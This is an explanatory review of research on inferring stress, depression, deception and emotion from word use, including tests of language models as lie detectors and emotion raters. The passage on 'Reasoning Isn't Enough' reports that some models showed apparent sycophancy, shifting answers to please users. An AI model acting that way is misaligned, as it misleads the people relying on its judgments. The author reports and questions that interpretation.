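*Natural language indicators of differential gene regulation in the human immune system* (Mehl, Raison and colleagues, 2017) claims that function words predict the activity of immune cells better than people's own reports of stress do. For two days, 143 healthy adults in Atlanta wore recorders that captured 30 to 50 seconds of sound about every ten minutes. The researchers transcribed what the participants said in 22,627 clips, about 4,070 words per person, and used LIWC to count 13 classes of function words. An average of 11 days later, the participants gave blood and filled in questionnaires about stress, depression, anxiety and loneliness.

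Mehl and colleagues measured the activity of 50 genes in the participants' immune cells. In people living with hardship, such as poverty or bereavement, genes that promote inflammation tend to be more active, and genes that help fight viruses and make antibodies tend to be less active. The researchers used a statistical model to predict this pattern, first from age, sex, race, body mass index and smoking. They then added how much each person talked, and finally each person's use of function words. Adding function words clearly improved the prediction (p < 0.0001).

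Self-reported stress predicted the hardship gene pattern only when the model also included language. Even then, people who reported more stress showed less of the pattern, the opposite of the expected result. Loneliness was the only questionnaire measure that predicted the pattern consistently.

The researchers propose that the brain detects threats automatically, through a system partly separate from conscious feelings, and that this system affects both speech and immune cells. If they are right, function words could reflect the state of the body and still be a poor guide to how someone feels. Their data fit this explanation, since no correlation between a language measure and a questionnaire score reached 0.25 in either direction.

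Steve Cole, the study's senior author, suggested in UCLA Health's *Language patterns reveal the body's biological response to stress* that phone apps and assistants such as Siri could use speech to give people a running "stress temperature". The study doesn't support that use, because a running measure would have to track changes within one person, and Mehl and colleagues took only one set of measurements from each participant. The link was also just as strong when at least a week separated the blood sample from the recordings, so it probably reflects lasting differences between people.

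It is also unclear which words matter. People with more of the hardship pattern said "they" less, and used more adverbs and more pronouns such as "it", "he" and "she". Their use of "I" did not reliably predict the pattern. When Mehl and colleagues left how much people talked out of the model, more articles and fewer conjunctions also predicted the pattern. People going through a breakup, by contrast, use fewer articles. The researchers had made no predictions about particular words and called these results provisional.

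Nobody appears to have replicated the study in the nine years since. The researchers fitted and tested their model on the same 143 people, so its accuracy for anyone else is unknown. The closest later work may be *Toward a Unified View of Cognitive and Biochemical Activity*, in which 90 heart patients learned a relaxation technique. Their word use changed and their blood markers of inflammation fell, but the training could have caused each change separately. Chung and Pennebaker describe a 1978 study of people with "Type A" personalities, whom doctors then considered prone to heart disease. Those who said "I" more had higher blood pressure, but in a later study that followed people over time, self-references did not predict heart disease.

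### Stress, sadness or just a personal subject

Frequent use of "I" is the most common finding in this research, but it occurs with too many other conditions to identify stress. *World Trade Center responders in their own words* found that people who responded to the attacks and said "I" more in interviews had worse symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The paper attributes this to self-focus, which it treats as common to PTSD and depression. In Guntuku and colleagues' study, stressed users also wrote words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "bipolar" more often, so the link between "I" and stress may partly reflect those conditions.

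Some other cues are also linked to more than one symptom. *Smartphone language features may help identify adverse post-traumatic neuropsychiatric sequelae* analyzed what people typed on their phones after a trauma. It found 14 language markers for seven kinds of symptom, with 22 links between markers and symptoms in all.

The type of text can affect I-talk roughly as much as any of these conditions. In Chung and Pennebaker's archive, "I" is more than twice as common in essays about emotional events as in neutral descriptions, where it makes up 2.63% of the words. That gap is almost as large as the one between Dreaddit's "stress" and "not stress" passages. Distance scores also vary with the type of text. In the study of domestic violence posts, a domestic violence forum had more distancing language than a fashion forum, but slightly less than a debating forum.

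To show that a pattern is specific to stress, researchers would have to measure stress, depression and anxiety in the same people, then test whether function words predict stress among those who are equally depressed and anxious. Adverbs might be worth testing first, because people who used more of them on Facebook reported more stress, and adverb use was also associated with the hardship pattern in immune cells. But in Mehl and colleagues' immune-cell study, people who used more adverbs did not report significantly more stress.

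## Do function words show that someone is lying?

On average, liars use some function words slightly more or less often than people telling the truth. The differences are too small to show whether a particular person is lying, and some reverse from one kind of lie to another. Lying matters to this topic because people often hide how they feel. A program that could recognize a false "I'm fine" would be inferring a feeling the writer had denied.

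### Five experiments on lying

The best-known evidence comes from Newman and colleagues, who collected 568 true and false statements from 287 students. In three experiments, students argued both for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, on video, in typing or in handwriting. In a fourth, they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes honestly and sometimes pretending to feel the opposite. In the fifth, half the students stole a dollar bill from a book, and everyone then denied the theft to an interrogator.

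Across the five experiments, liars used fewer first-person singular pronouns, third-person pronouns and "exclusive" words, such as "but", "except" and "without". They also used more negative emotion words and motion verbs, such as "walk" and "go", but both are content words.

An equation that combined these five counts classified 61% of the statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On the abortion statements, it classified 67% correctly, while human judges who read the same statements got 52%. The judges believed 74% of the true statements and 71% of the false ones.

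The 67% overstates the equation's accuracy, because Newman and colleagues tested it on the same statements they had fitted it to. In a stricter test, they fitted an equation to four of the experiments and tried it on the fifth. Accuracy was 59%, 59% and 67% for the three abortion experiments, or about 61% overall, but each of those equations was fitted partly to the other two abortion experiments. Accuracy was 53% for the descriptions of friends and 48% for the thefts, neither distinguishable from guessing. The result for friends is especially discouraging, because misrepresenting one's feelings about someone is the closest of these tasks to hiding a mood.

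The human judges' 52% is typical. Hauch's *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (2015) reports that people were right 54% of the time in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, which covered more than 24,000 judgments. They recognized 61% of true statements but only 48% of lies. Hauch also cites a later meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, who concluded that lies are hard to detect because the signs are weak, and that people mostly don't rely on the wrong signs, such as a lack of eye contact.

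### Pronouns in 44 studies

An earlier meta-analysis found almost no link between lying and self-references, with an average effect of 0.01. Newman and colleagues called that estimate premature, because some of the underlying studies counted words such as "I" and "me" while others counted how often the speaker was the subject of a sentence.

*Are computers effective lie detectors?*, a meta-analysis of 79 cues in 44 studies, largely avoids this problem because it includes only studies in which software identified the cues. Hauch gives the full results. The effects below are in Hedges's g, which can be read like Cohen's d. They are positive when truth-tellers used the words more and negative when liars did.

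| Words counted | Expected to be more common in | Effect, g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First-person singular ("I", "me", "my") | True accounts | -0.06 (-0.13 to 0.00) |
| First-person plural ("we", "us") | True accounts | 0.06 (-0.01 to 0.13) |
| All first-person pronouns | True accounts | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.22) |
| Second-person pronouns ("you") | Lies | -0.10 (-0.17 to -0.02) |
| Third-person pronouns ("he", "she", "they") | Lies | -0.10 (-0.16 to -0.04) |
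| Exclusive words ("but", "except") | True accounts | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.31) |
| Negations ("no", "not", "never") | Lies | -0.15 (-0.22 to -0.09) |
| Negative emotion words of all kinds | Lies | -0.07 (-0.15 to 0.01) |
| Anger words only | Lies | -0.27 (-0.35 to -0.19) |

In a meta-analysis, liars used "I", "me" and "my" about as often as truth-tellers did. Pennebaker told UT Austin in 2011 that people who are telling the truth "use 'I' more". Liars did use fewer first-person pronouns overall, but only after the researchers excluded one study with a very large effect in the opposite direction. Pennebaker also said that liars avoid prepositions, but the meta-analysis found an effect of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

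Exclusive words were the best indicator of lying among the function words in the table, but if half of a group is lying, a difference of 0.24 is enough to classify only about 55% of people correctly. Stressed Facebook users also wrote more negations, so a message full of "not" and "can't" might come from a liar or from an honest person under stress.

Several other predictions failed. The researchers expected liars to sound less certain, but liars used certainty words such as "always" about as often as truth-tellers did, and tentative words such as "maybe" slightly less often (0.13). Liars may avoid sounding unsure because they want to be believed. Real memories are supposed to be richer in context than invented ones, yet words for time and place did not differ reliably between liars and truth-tellers. Lying may make people anxious, but only anger words became more common, not anxiety words.

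### When the cues reverse

The near-zero average for "I" combines effects in opposite directions. Liars used first-person singular pronouns less than truth-tellers did when the subject was unpleasant, such as a confession of wrongdoing (0.27), but more when it was neutral (-0.25). They also used them less in face-to-face conversation (0.34) and more when they had no conversation partner (-0.22). Culture may matter too. Hauch cites a study in which North African participants used first-person pronouns most when lying, while White British participants used them most when telling the truth.

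Negative emotion words were more common in lies about personal experiences (-0.37) but not in lies about attitudes (0.03). The researchers had expected smaller differences among highly motivated liars, who they thought would control their words better. Instead, the difference in negative emotion words was largest in that group (-0.56) and almost zero among liars with a low or moderate incentive. However, only two studies of negative emotion words had highly motivated liars, and the groups of studies overlap in other ways. For example, studies of unpleasant subjects may also be more likely to use an interviewer, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changed the language.

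Conversation by computer is the closest of these settings to a chat with an assistant. There, liars and truth-tellers did not differ reliably in their use of "I" (-0.04) or exclusive words (-0.02), although each figure comes from only two studies. Liars wrote more words than truth-tellers (-0.41), whereas across all settings they wrote fewer. *On lying and being lied to*, an analysis of 242 transcripts of text conversations, likewise found that liars wrote more, but it found that they used fewer pronouns referring to themselves.

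### Why a classifier trained on one kind of lie fails on another

A classifier learns whatever separates the true texts from the false ones in its training data. Students who defend their real view on abortion can give their own reasons and qualify them, which requires words like "I" and "but". In Newman and colleagues' typed abortion essays, "I" and similar pronouns were 0.85 standard deviations more common when the writer was sincere, but in the mock thefts they were 0.24 standard deviations more common among the thieves. An equation that learned from the essays to treat "I" as a sign of honesty will therefore tend to classify the thieves as truthful.

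Some of what classifiers learn may have nothing to do with lying. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports on software that detects lies from words. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews, with genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A classifier can do well on that collection just by distinguishing travelers from paid workers.

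The 3,653 classifiers had an average accuracy of 74.4%, far better than people. But the estimate for offline experiments, such as laboratory studies, was only 62%. Researchers had tested just 24% of all the classifiers they built on a separate dataset, where accuracy was 4.7 percentage points lower on average. Loconte and colleagues also cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance when the kind of lie changed, for instance when a classifier trained on false opinions had to recognize false plans. Only 12% of the reports came from researchers who could fully verify which statements were true.

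In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tried to remove such accidental differences. In the improved version of their experiment, German and English speakers picked a statement they strongly believed, for example about the health benefits of gluten-free bread, then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite claim. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum.

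None of the usual cues, including pronouns and negations, correlated significantly with lying in either language. Some cues did in four older English datasets, but they were different in each. In one collection of essays on moral controversies, "I" was more common in the sincere essays, much as in the abortion experiments. Perhaps people need "I" to explain a moral conviction but not to argue about a topic like bread. Classifiers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on those essays, where about 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but were close to chance on the new texts.

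All these datasets are a poor guide to what someone types to an assistant. The participants lied because a researcher told them to, usually about a subject the researcher had chosen, and they lost little or nothing if they failed. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed were about outright fabrication, but real lies more often consist of a false detail in a mostly true account. A user who leaves out the reason for a question, or says a deadline is no problem when it is, may invent nothing. Newman and colleagues' statements were also longer, averaging between 124 and 529 words depending on the experiment, while the cover-letter messages have 20 words each.

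### Language models as lie detectors

Language models might detect contradictions or implausible claims that word counts miss. In most published tests, though, they have done about as badly as people, and their errors are often mostly of one kind, either judging lies true or judging true statements false. Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. Researchers measure it as the share of statements judged true, so if half the statements are lies, an unbiased judge would score about 50%.

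In Markowitz and Hancock's *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people judged 59% to 64% of statements true and were right 50% to 53% of the time. Early chatbots judged 67% to 99% true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) tested eight newer models, including "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models had less truth bias than the others but still more than people.

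Several advanced models in that study did well on true statements and badly on lies. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* interprets this as sycophancy, a tendency to shift an answer towards what will please the user. The result doesn't require that interpretation, since any judge that calls most statements true will show the same pattern.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*. The model did best on statements about people's feelings toward friends, getting just under 58% right and judging about 72% true. Among people who denied cheating in a game, it judged more than three-quarters to be lying. It did worse than chance on interviews that people judge correctly over 70% of the time. With a realistic share of liars, its accuracy fell to 15.9%. Markowitz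 told MSUToday (2025) that the research was partly meant to caution professionals about using language models to detect lies.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether models detect lies better when told what to look for. Before each judgment, they gave the model the core principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, they also supplied relevant passages from the theory's main publications. The four models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, made 39,200 judgments of 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and denials of cheating.

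Overall accuracy was 54.6%, almost exactly the human average, and the extra passages made no difference. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% depending on the theory, but the share of statements the models judged true ranged from 32% to 88%. That share was highest with truth-default theory, which holds that most people are honest most of the time. The theories changed the models' default answer but did little to help them tell lies from truths. A model's confident verdict may therefore depend more on its instructions than on the statement it is judging.

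Markowitz and Levine cite a 2025 study by Miah and others in which models did better, reaching nearly 80% on testimony from real trials, though they were only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Court cases supply facts and circumstances that a model can weigh, so the models may not have relied on style. The labels also came from verdicts and evidence, so a model could do well by judging who was guilty.

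Examples can help too, if they come from the same source as the statement. When Velutharambath and colleagues put similar labeled texts in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model reached 0.75 or more on two of the older datasets. On the new arguments, models stayed near chance with nearly every prompt. One prompt produced a much higher score on one measure, but mostly because the model labeled everything a lie. Larger models did not do substantially better. When models were wrong, their explanations often cited the factual correctness of a statement, which is no evidence that the writer believed it.

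Loconte and colleagues found the same pattern across studies. Language models trained further on labeled lies were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical classifiers, while large models, most of which were only prompted, were 1.2 points less accurate. Their search ended in March 2025, and most of the models in the other studies are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Stronger models may be better at spotting implausible content, but they can't gain much from pronouns if liars and truth-tellers use them alike, as they did in Velutharambath and colleagues' data.

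### Do checkable details work better?

Defenders of verbal lie detection reply that counting function words was always the wrong method. In the verifiability approach, an investigator looks for checkable details, such as the name of a witness or the time of a phone call. Honest people should offer more of them, because liars risk exposure if anyone follows up. In other methods, trained raters assess the content of a whole statement. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, for example, they look for 19 features, including spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting, which liars tend to avoid.

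Loconte and colleagues collect figures that support part of this reply. Single word-count cues correspond to 55.2% accuracy, and verifiable details to 59.7%. Content-based methods reach about 70%. Interviews designed to make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews.

However, the 55% and 70% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for single cues and the second is for methods that combine many. Software that combines many cues averages 74.4%, so some of the manual methods' advantage probably comes from combining cues rather than from having people rate the content. Researchers have also often tested the manual methods on the same small samples they used to develop them, which inflates accuracy, as it did for Newman and colleagues' equation.

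Content-based theories didn't turn language models into good lie detectors either. In the 2026 study by Markowitz and Levine, the highest accuracy was only 58.8%, from a theory in which judges look for details and complications. With the verifiability approach, the models called about two-thirds of statements lies, when half of them were. These results don't rule out the more modest use that Loconte and colleagues suggest, where software finds the relevant details and a person judges what they mean.

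The defenders are probably right that content is more informative than function words. But their methods work best on accounts of events, where an honest person can give details that others can check. Someone who spent the evening at a restaurant, for example, can name the street and produce a receipt. The message "I'm fine, just busy" is a claim about a feeling, so a lack of such details wouldn't show that it was false.

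## What can one message say about one person?

How often someone writes "I" in a single message should, by itself, hardly change an estimate of whether that person is depressed. Studies of I-talk report averages over many people, so applying their results to one user takes some arithmetic. The calculation here starts from the correlation of 0.10 between depression and I-talk reported in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*.

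### From a correlation to a flag

A correlation can be converted into a gap between two groups, people with depression and people without it. Measured as Cohen's d, the gap for groups of equal size is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.20 / √0.99 ≈ 0.20.

This is an approximation, because the correlation came from questionnaire scores rather than from two separate groups. But if I-talk and depression scores both follow bell curves, and the top 10% of depression scorers count as depressed, the gap is also about 0.20.

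I-talk averages 4.99% of words across the six kinds of text in the *LIWC2015 Development Manual* (2015), with a typical standard deviation of 2.46 percentage points. The gap of 0.20 standard deviations is therefore about half a percentage point, or one extra "I" or "my" in every 200 words.

The next conversion gives the AUC:

AUC = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56.

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, so Φ(0.14) is the share of a bell curve below a point 0.14 standard deviations above its mean. The √2 is there because the difference between two people's scores varies more than either score alone. A random depressed person would therefore use more I-talk than a random non-depressed person 56% of the time.

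A system also needs a cutoff to flag individual users. Suppose it flags the top 10% of non-depressed people, which puts the cutoff 1.28 standard deviations above their average. Depressed people average 0.20 standard deviations higher, so the same cutoff is only 1.08 standard deviations above their average, and the system flags about 14% of them.

If 10% of users are depressed, then among 1,000 users the system flags 14 of the 100 who are depressed, misses the other 86, and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who aren't. The positive predictive value is 14 / 104, so a flagged user's chance of being depressed is about 13.5%, up from 10% before the flag.

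A more precise estimate of the correlation would barely change this, because the ends of the published interval, 0.07 and 0.13, give positive predictive values of about 12% and 15%. A stricter cutoff doesn't help much either. If the system flags only 1% of non-depressed people, about 16% of its flags are correct, but it misses 98 of the 100 depressed users.

### How many words does it take?

The arithmetic so far has been for texts as long as the ones in the research. A short message is a small sample of someone's words, so its rate of I-talk can be far from their usual rate by chance, just as a poll of 50 voters can be far from the election result. If a share p of a person's words are I-words, and each word is an independent draw, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for n words is √(p(1 − p) / n). With p = 5%, this is 3.1 percentage points for 50 words and 0.7 for 1,000.

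Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. If the manual's figure of 2.46 points is the real spread between people, reliability is 2.46² / (2.46² + standard error²).

| Words in the text | Standard error (percentage points) | Reliability if words were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.39 |
| 250 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
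| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.98 |

On these figures, 250 words would be quite good and 1,000 excellent, but the formula assumes that each word is an independent draw, which isn't true of real writing. Someone who starts a message about their exam results will probably keep saying "I" until they change the subject, so 250 words on one topic contain much less information about their habits than the formula implies. The manual's spread also mixes differences between people with differences between texts by the same person.

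Lazarević, Bjekić and colleagues (2020), in *Ambulatory assessment of language use*, measured the size of the problem by asking 250 Serbian students to write down whatever came to mind for ten minutes, on ten occasions over two months. The texts averaged 244 words. For I-words, the reliability of one text was 0.24, compared with about 0.76 in the formula. The average of all ten texts reached 0.76.

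I-word use was measured less reliably in speech. Another 74 students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every six minutes for three days. Reliability was only 0.19 for one day's speech, about 682 words, and 0.42 for all three days together. In both studies, roughly 80% of the variation in I-word use was within the same person from one occasion to the next.

Serbian speakers often leave out the subject pronoun, so the exact figures may not hold for English. But Lazarević and colleagues cite a study of English text messages in which the stability of grammatical word categories averaged just 0.14.

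The same arithmetic applies to the two cover-letter messages, which have 20 words each. Noise shrinks a correlation in proportion to the square root of the reliability. If the correlation of 0.10 came from texts of 1,000 words, it falls to about 0.10 × √(0.20 / 0.93), or 0.05, in a 20-word message. Even an I-talk score as high as the second writer's 20% would be only about 1.3 times as common among depressed people as among others. With a base rate of 10%, the second writer has roughly a 12.5% chance of being depressed, and the first writer, who used no I-words, has roughly a 9% chance. That difference is probably still too large, because a request to shorten a letter is close to the impersonal writing in which the link between I-talk and depression disappears.

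### A much better detector and a much rarer condition

Suppose a system correctly identifies 90% of the people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly rules out the condition in 99% of those who don't (its specificity), which is far better than word counts have achieved. If 10% of users have the condition, then in every 1,000 users the system correctly flags 90 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 who don't, so 91% of its flags are correct.

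Now suppose only 0.15% of users have the condition. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about the same share of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 100,000 users, 150 have the condition, and the system flags 135 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,850, or about 999 people. The positive predictive value is 135 / 1,134, or about 12%.

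A flagged user is still about 80 times as likely to have the condition as a random user, so the flag is very informative even though it is usually wrong. For half its flags to be correct, the system would have to wrongly flag only about 0.14% of unaffected users instead of 1%. If the I-talk flag worked as well for this condition as for depression, it would be right about once in 480 flags.

### What helps

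Collecting messages from many occasions helps more than collecting one long message. If the correlation of 0.10 came from texts as unreliable as a single text from one of the Serbian students, averaging ten such texts would raise the correlation to about 0.18. At the same cutoff and a 10% base rate, the positive predictive value would then rise from 13.5% to about 17%. Even perfect knowledge of someone's usual I-talk would raise it only to about 18%, because the link between pronouns and depression is weak.

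Haber (2015), in *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, compared personality scores calculated from LIWC's word counts for samples of people's online writing with the scores for everything the same people had written. Samples needed about 4,000 to 5,000 words to come within 10 percentiles of the full-text score on average, and far more to do so with 95% confidence. Tweets posted close together were also less accurate than the same number picked at random, presumably because people stay on a subject or in a mood for a while. An assistant that has seen a user only during one difficult week therefore has a worse baseline than the number of words it has seen suggests.

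A personal baseline is most useful for inferring states. Comparing a user with their own average removes the effects of whatever stays constant, such as age, first language or a lifelong habit of saying "I think". The low reliability figures may also partly reflect changes in mood, which are noise when measuring a trait but the target when measuring a state.

Even with a baseline, the change has to be large enough to detect. In the experiment by Tuck and colleagues, I-talk was 2.2 percentage points higher in sad stories than in happy ones. If I-words normally make up 5% of a user's words, a message would need about 400 words for a rise of that size to be twice the standard error, even assuming that words are independent and the baseline is known perfectly. Ordinary mood changes seem to have much smaller effects, judging by the patients in Mannheim. A baseline also doesn't help where there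 is no link, as among the Black Facebook users in Rai and colleagues' study.

Combining several cues also helps, but the gains are limited. If cues were independent, their combined gap would grow with the square root of their number, so reaching an AUC of 0.80 would take about 35 cues as strong as I-talk. But function-word cues overlap heavily, partly because using more of one kind of word leaves less room for the others. Even with all of LIWC's categories, Guntuku and colleagues predicted stress only slightly better than they did from age, gender and race. A different kind of cue, such as a sentence about losing a job, is likely to add more than another pronoun count.

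### What misleads

Genre affects I-talk far more than depression does. In the *LIWC2015 Development Manual*, average I-talk ranges from 0.63% of words in *New York Times* articles to 8.66% in essays about emotional topics. That 8-point range is about 16 times the average gap between depressed and non-depressed people. A user's I-talk could vary across much of that range in one day if they asked for help with a news article and then with a letter to an estranged brother.

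Norms from one medium don't apply to another. Haber found large differences between Twitter, business email and a company's internal sites in 54 of LIWC's 68 categories. A score for openness that was high on Twitter would have been low for the company's wiki pages. The LIWC2015 norms include no messages to chatbots and leave out all texts under 25 words, so they can't show what counts as high I-talk in a short prompt.

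Many prompts are also commands, which need no subject. "Make it shorter and keep the dates" has an I-talk score of 0% no matter who types it. Chance also produces many zeros. Someone whose usual rate is exactly 5% would use no I-words in about 36% of their 20-word messages. A low score is therefore not evidence that a user is fine.

Pasted text is a simpler problem, if the system can recognize it. If a user pastes in a sister's angry email and asks how to reply, a program that counts every word in the message will partly measure the sister's emotions. Haber removed quoted text from replies and forwarded emails for this reason. An assistant would have to do the same, but pasted text often arrives without quotation marks.

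People writing in a second language bring habits from their first. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) uses classifiers that identify authors' native languages from English abstracts. For native Chinese speakers, such classifiers reach an F1 of 0.81 to 0.89, according to the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift*. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. First-language habits can affect the same small words used to infer mood. Russian has no articles, so a Russian speaker may leave out "the" in English, but the people in Seraj and colleagues' study also used fewer articles as a breakup approached.

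AI editing may be the most awkward of these problems, because it removes function words such as pronouns but adds emotion words. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 86 student essays from 2021, along with an expert's feedback on each, and asked for revisions. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, and by 31% to 56% even when asked for only minimal edits. The students' own revisions typically changed each class of word by less than 5%. The models' general revisions also added 37% to 54% more positive language and 24% to 38% more negative language.

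If I-words decline as much as pronouns overall, even a minimal edit would reduce them from 5% of a user's words to between 2.2% and 3.5%. That drop is at least three times the average difference in I-word use between depressed and non-depressed people.

The link between words and traits can survive when a language model polishes the writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict people's traits from their writing, then tested them on versions that language models had polished. For personality, F1 fell from 0.658 to 0.602, still above the 0.514 expected by chance. The correlation between neuroticism and the use of negative emotion words was about as strong after polishing (r = 0.199) as before (r = 0.190).

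Sourati and colleagues also report that polishing eliminated some other links, but a few of these had only fallen below the threshold for statistical significance. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

These results are compatible with the large drop in pronouns that Abdulhai and colleagues found. If a model edits everyone's text, everyone's pronoun count falls, but the people who used the most may still use the most. Sourati and colleagues tested this case by polishing every text. In practice, some of an assistant's users edit their messages with AI and others don't, so a fixed cutoff for I-talk would partly separate these two groups. A personal baseline would have a similar problem, because a user who stopped polishing their messages would suddenly seem more self-focused.

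## How accurately do language models infer feelings from text?

Language models infer feelings from text far more accurately than methods that count pronouns, mostly because the models can use what people state and describe. In a 2026 competition, one system's estimates of how pleasant writers' feelings were had a correlation of 0.67 with the writers' own ratings. Few tests use writers' own reports of their feelings, and a high score on another kind of test may be weak evidence of how well a model can infer its user's feelings.

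### Scores against the writers' own ratings

The competition was Task 2 of SemEval-2026, part of a yearly series in which research teams build competing systems for the same language problem. Its data came from the American service-industry workers who described their feelings in short essays or lists of feeling words. They also rated their valence from 0 to 4 and their arousal from 0 to 2. The training data contained 2,764 texts by 137 workers.

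Hryhoryeva and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 example texts with the workers' own ratings of valence (how pleasant they felt) and arousal (how energized they felt). For each new text, the model picked one of 15 feelings, such as "somewhat jittery" or "content, calm", which the researchers converted into the two ratings. These correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal. The organizers' baseline, a simple formula applied to the output of an older language model called BERT, reached 0.557 and 0.299.

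The official score combines two correlations, one between different workers and one between texts by the same worker. It therefore mixes a model's ability to tell which workers are generally happier with its ability to track changes in one worker's mood.

The improvement in arousal scores came largely from workers whose earlier texts and ratings were available as examples. Using a stronger model seems to have mattered less. In one comparison on development data, GPT-5 scored 0.359 for arousal and the smaller GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.351. This fits El-Tawil and colleagues' observation that people express arousal more through their voice than through their words.

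Neither the word lists nor the essays test how well a model infers feelings from subtle cues. One worker's list reads "Happy, Excited, Motivation, Energy, Mindful". It has no function words and describes no events, so a model needs only the meanings of the words. The system did about as well on essays alone, at 0.685 for valence and 0.500 for arousal, but the essays often state feelings too. In one, the writer reports feeling energetic and says that Friday makes them happy.

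Even a stated feeling can mislead. The worker who listed "Happy" and "Excited" rated their valence at 2, the middle of the scale. The model predicted 4 without the worker's history and 2 with it. The worker chose the same point on the rating grid for all four texts that Hryhoryeva and colleagues print. Perhaps this person used "happy" for an ordinary mood, or perhaps they always clicked in the same place. The researchers list unchanging ratings among the problems with the data, so a model may sometimes gain accuracy by learning how someone fills in a form.

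Much smaller models can do this task fairly well. *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Tee, 2026) combined RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with a dictionary that rates words for qualities such as pleasantness. That system's average correlation was 0.547, while GPT-5's two scores average 0.61. The stronger models OpenAI has released since GPT-5 may not score much higher if the limit is what the workers wrote or how consistently they rated themselves.

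### Why earlier ratings forecast changes better than text

The competition also asked teams to forecast how much a worker's next rating would differ from the current one. Text helped little, and it made the baseline's forecasts worse.

| Forecast based on | Valence, r | Arousal, r |
|---|---|---|
| Recent ratings and the worker's identity (winning system) | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| Current rating only (baseline) | 0.615 | 0.670 |
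| Current rating and text (baseline) | 0.430 | 0.405 |

Prompting a language model didn't help either. On the development data, the model's best correlations were 0.469 for valence and 0.607 for arousal, compared with 0.520 and 0.609 for the formula that used only the current rating.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The change is the next rating minus the current one, so a worker who gives the top rating today can only stay there or go down. Suppose that all ratings vary at random around the same average, with variance σ². The covariance between the current rating and the change is then −σ², and the variance of the change is 2σ², which gives

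r = −σ² / (σ × √2 σ) = −1 / √2 ≈ −0.71.

A formula that always predicts a return to the average would therefore score about 0.71 even if nobody could foresee the next mood. No score in the table is higher, so the scores are not good evidence that any of the systems can predict how a person will feel.

Text is also at a disadvantage because it mostly describes how the worker feels now, which the current rating already records, and it can't include whatever happens before the next rating. Adding text also gives the formula hundreds of extra numbers to fit, which makes it more likely to fit accidental patterns in a small dataset. The test had only 46 forecasts, and Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that small changes to the data moved the scores substantially.

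An assistant rarely has a user's ratings, so it can't rely on them as the winning system did.

### Guessing the word that the writer used

Researchers can also compare a model's guess with the writer's own word for the feeling. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, using phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word. They removed the emotion word and asked 14 language models to fill it in. The posts averaged 259 words, and the missing words covered 251 different emotions.

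OpenAI's GPT-4o found the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% when the prompt included four similar posts with their answers. An exact match is a harsh standard, since "angry" counts as wrong if the writer put "furious". Shu and colleagues therefore also converted each word into a profile that marks which of eight basic emotions it involves and whether it is positive or negative. GPT-4o matched the full profile 39% of the time, or 44% with the similar posts.

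RoBERTa, a tiny model by current standards, matched the writers' exact words 32% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in missing words, so its result suggests that the test partly measures knowledge of which words people tend to choose. The writers often used plain words such as "happy", "scared" and "tired", while the best general-purpose models overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "grateful".

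GPT-4o's score stayed the same when the researchers gave it whole posts, which were about 1,000 words longer than the extracts. It also did no better when told to think step by step, and most of the other models did worse with that instruction.

Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's word had different profiles. Three emotion experts chose the word that fit better, without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. All three experts made the same choice for only 36% of the posts.

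The experts' choices show that GPT-4o's answers are plausible to a reader, not that it identified the writers' feelings more accurately than the writers did. Li and colleagues found the same gap between perceived and self-reported emotion in social media posts. A plausible answer may be enough for a novelist who wants a better adjective, but it is less useful when an assistant has to determine whether a particular user is frightened or merely annoyed.

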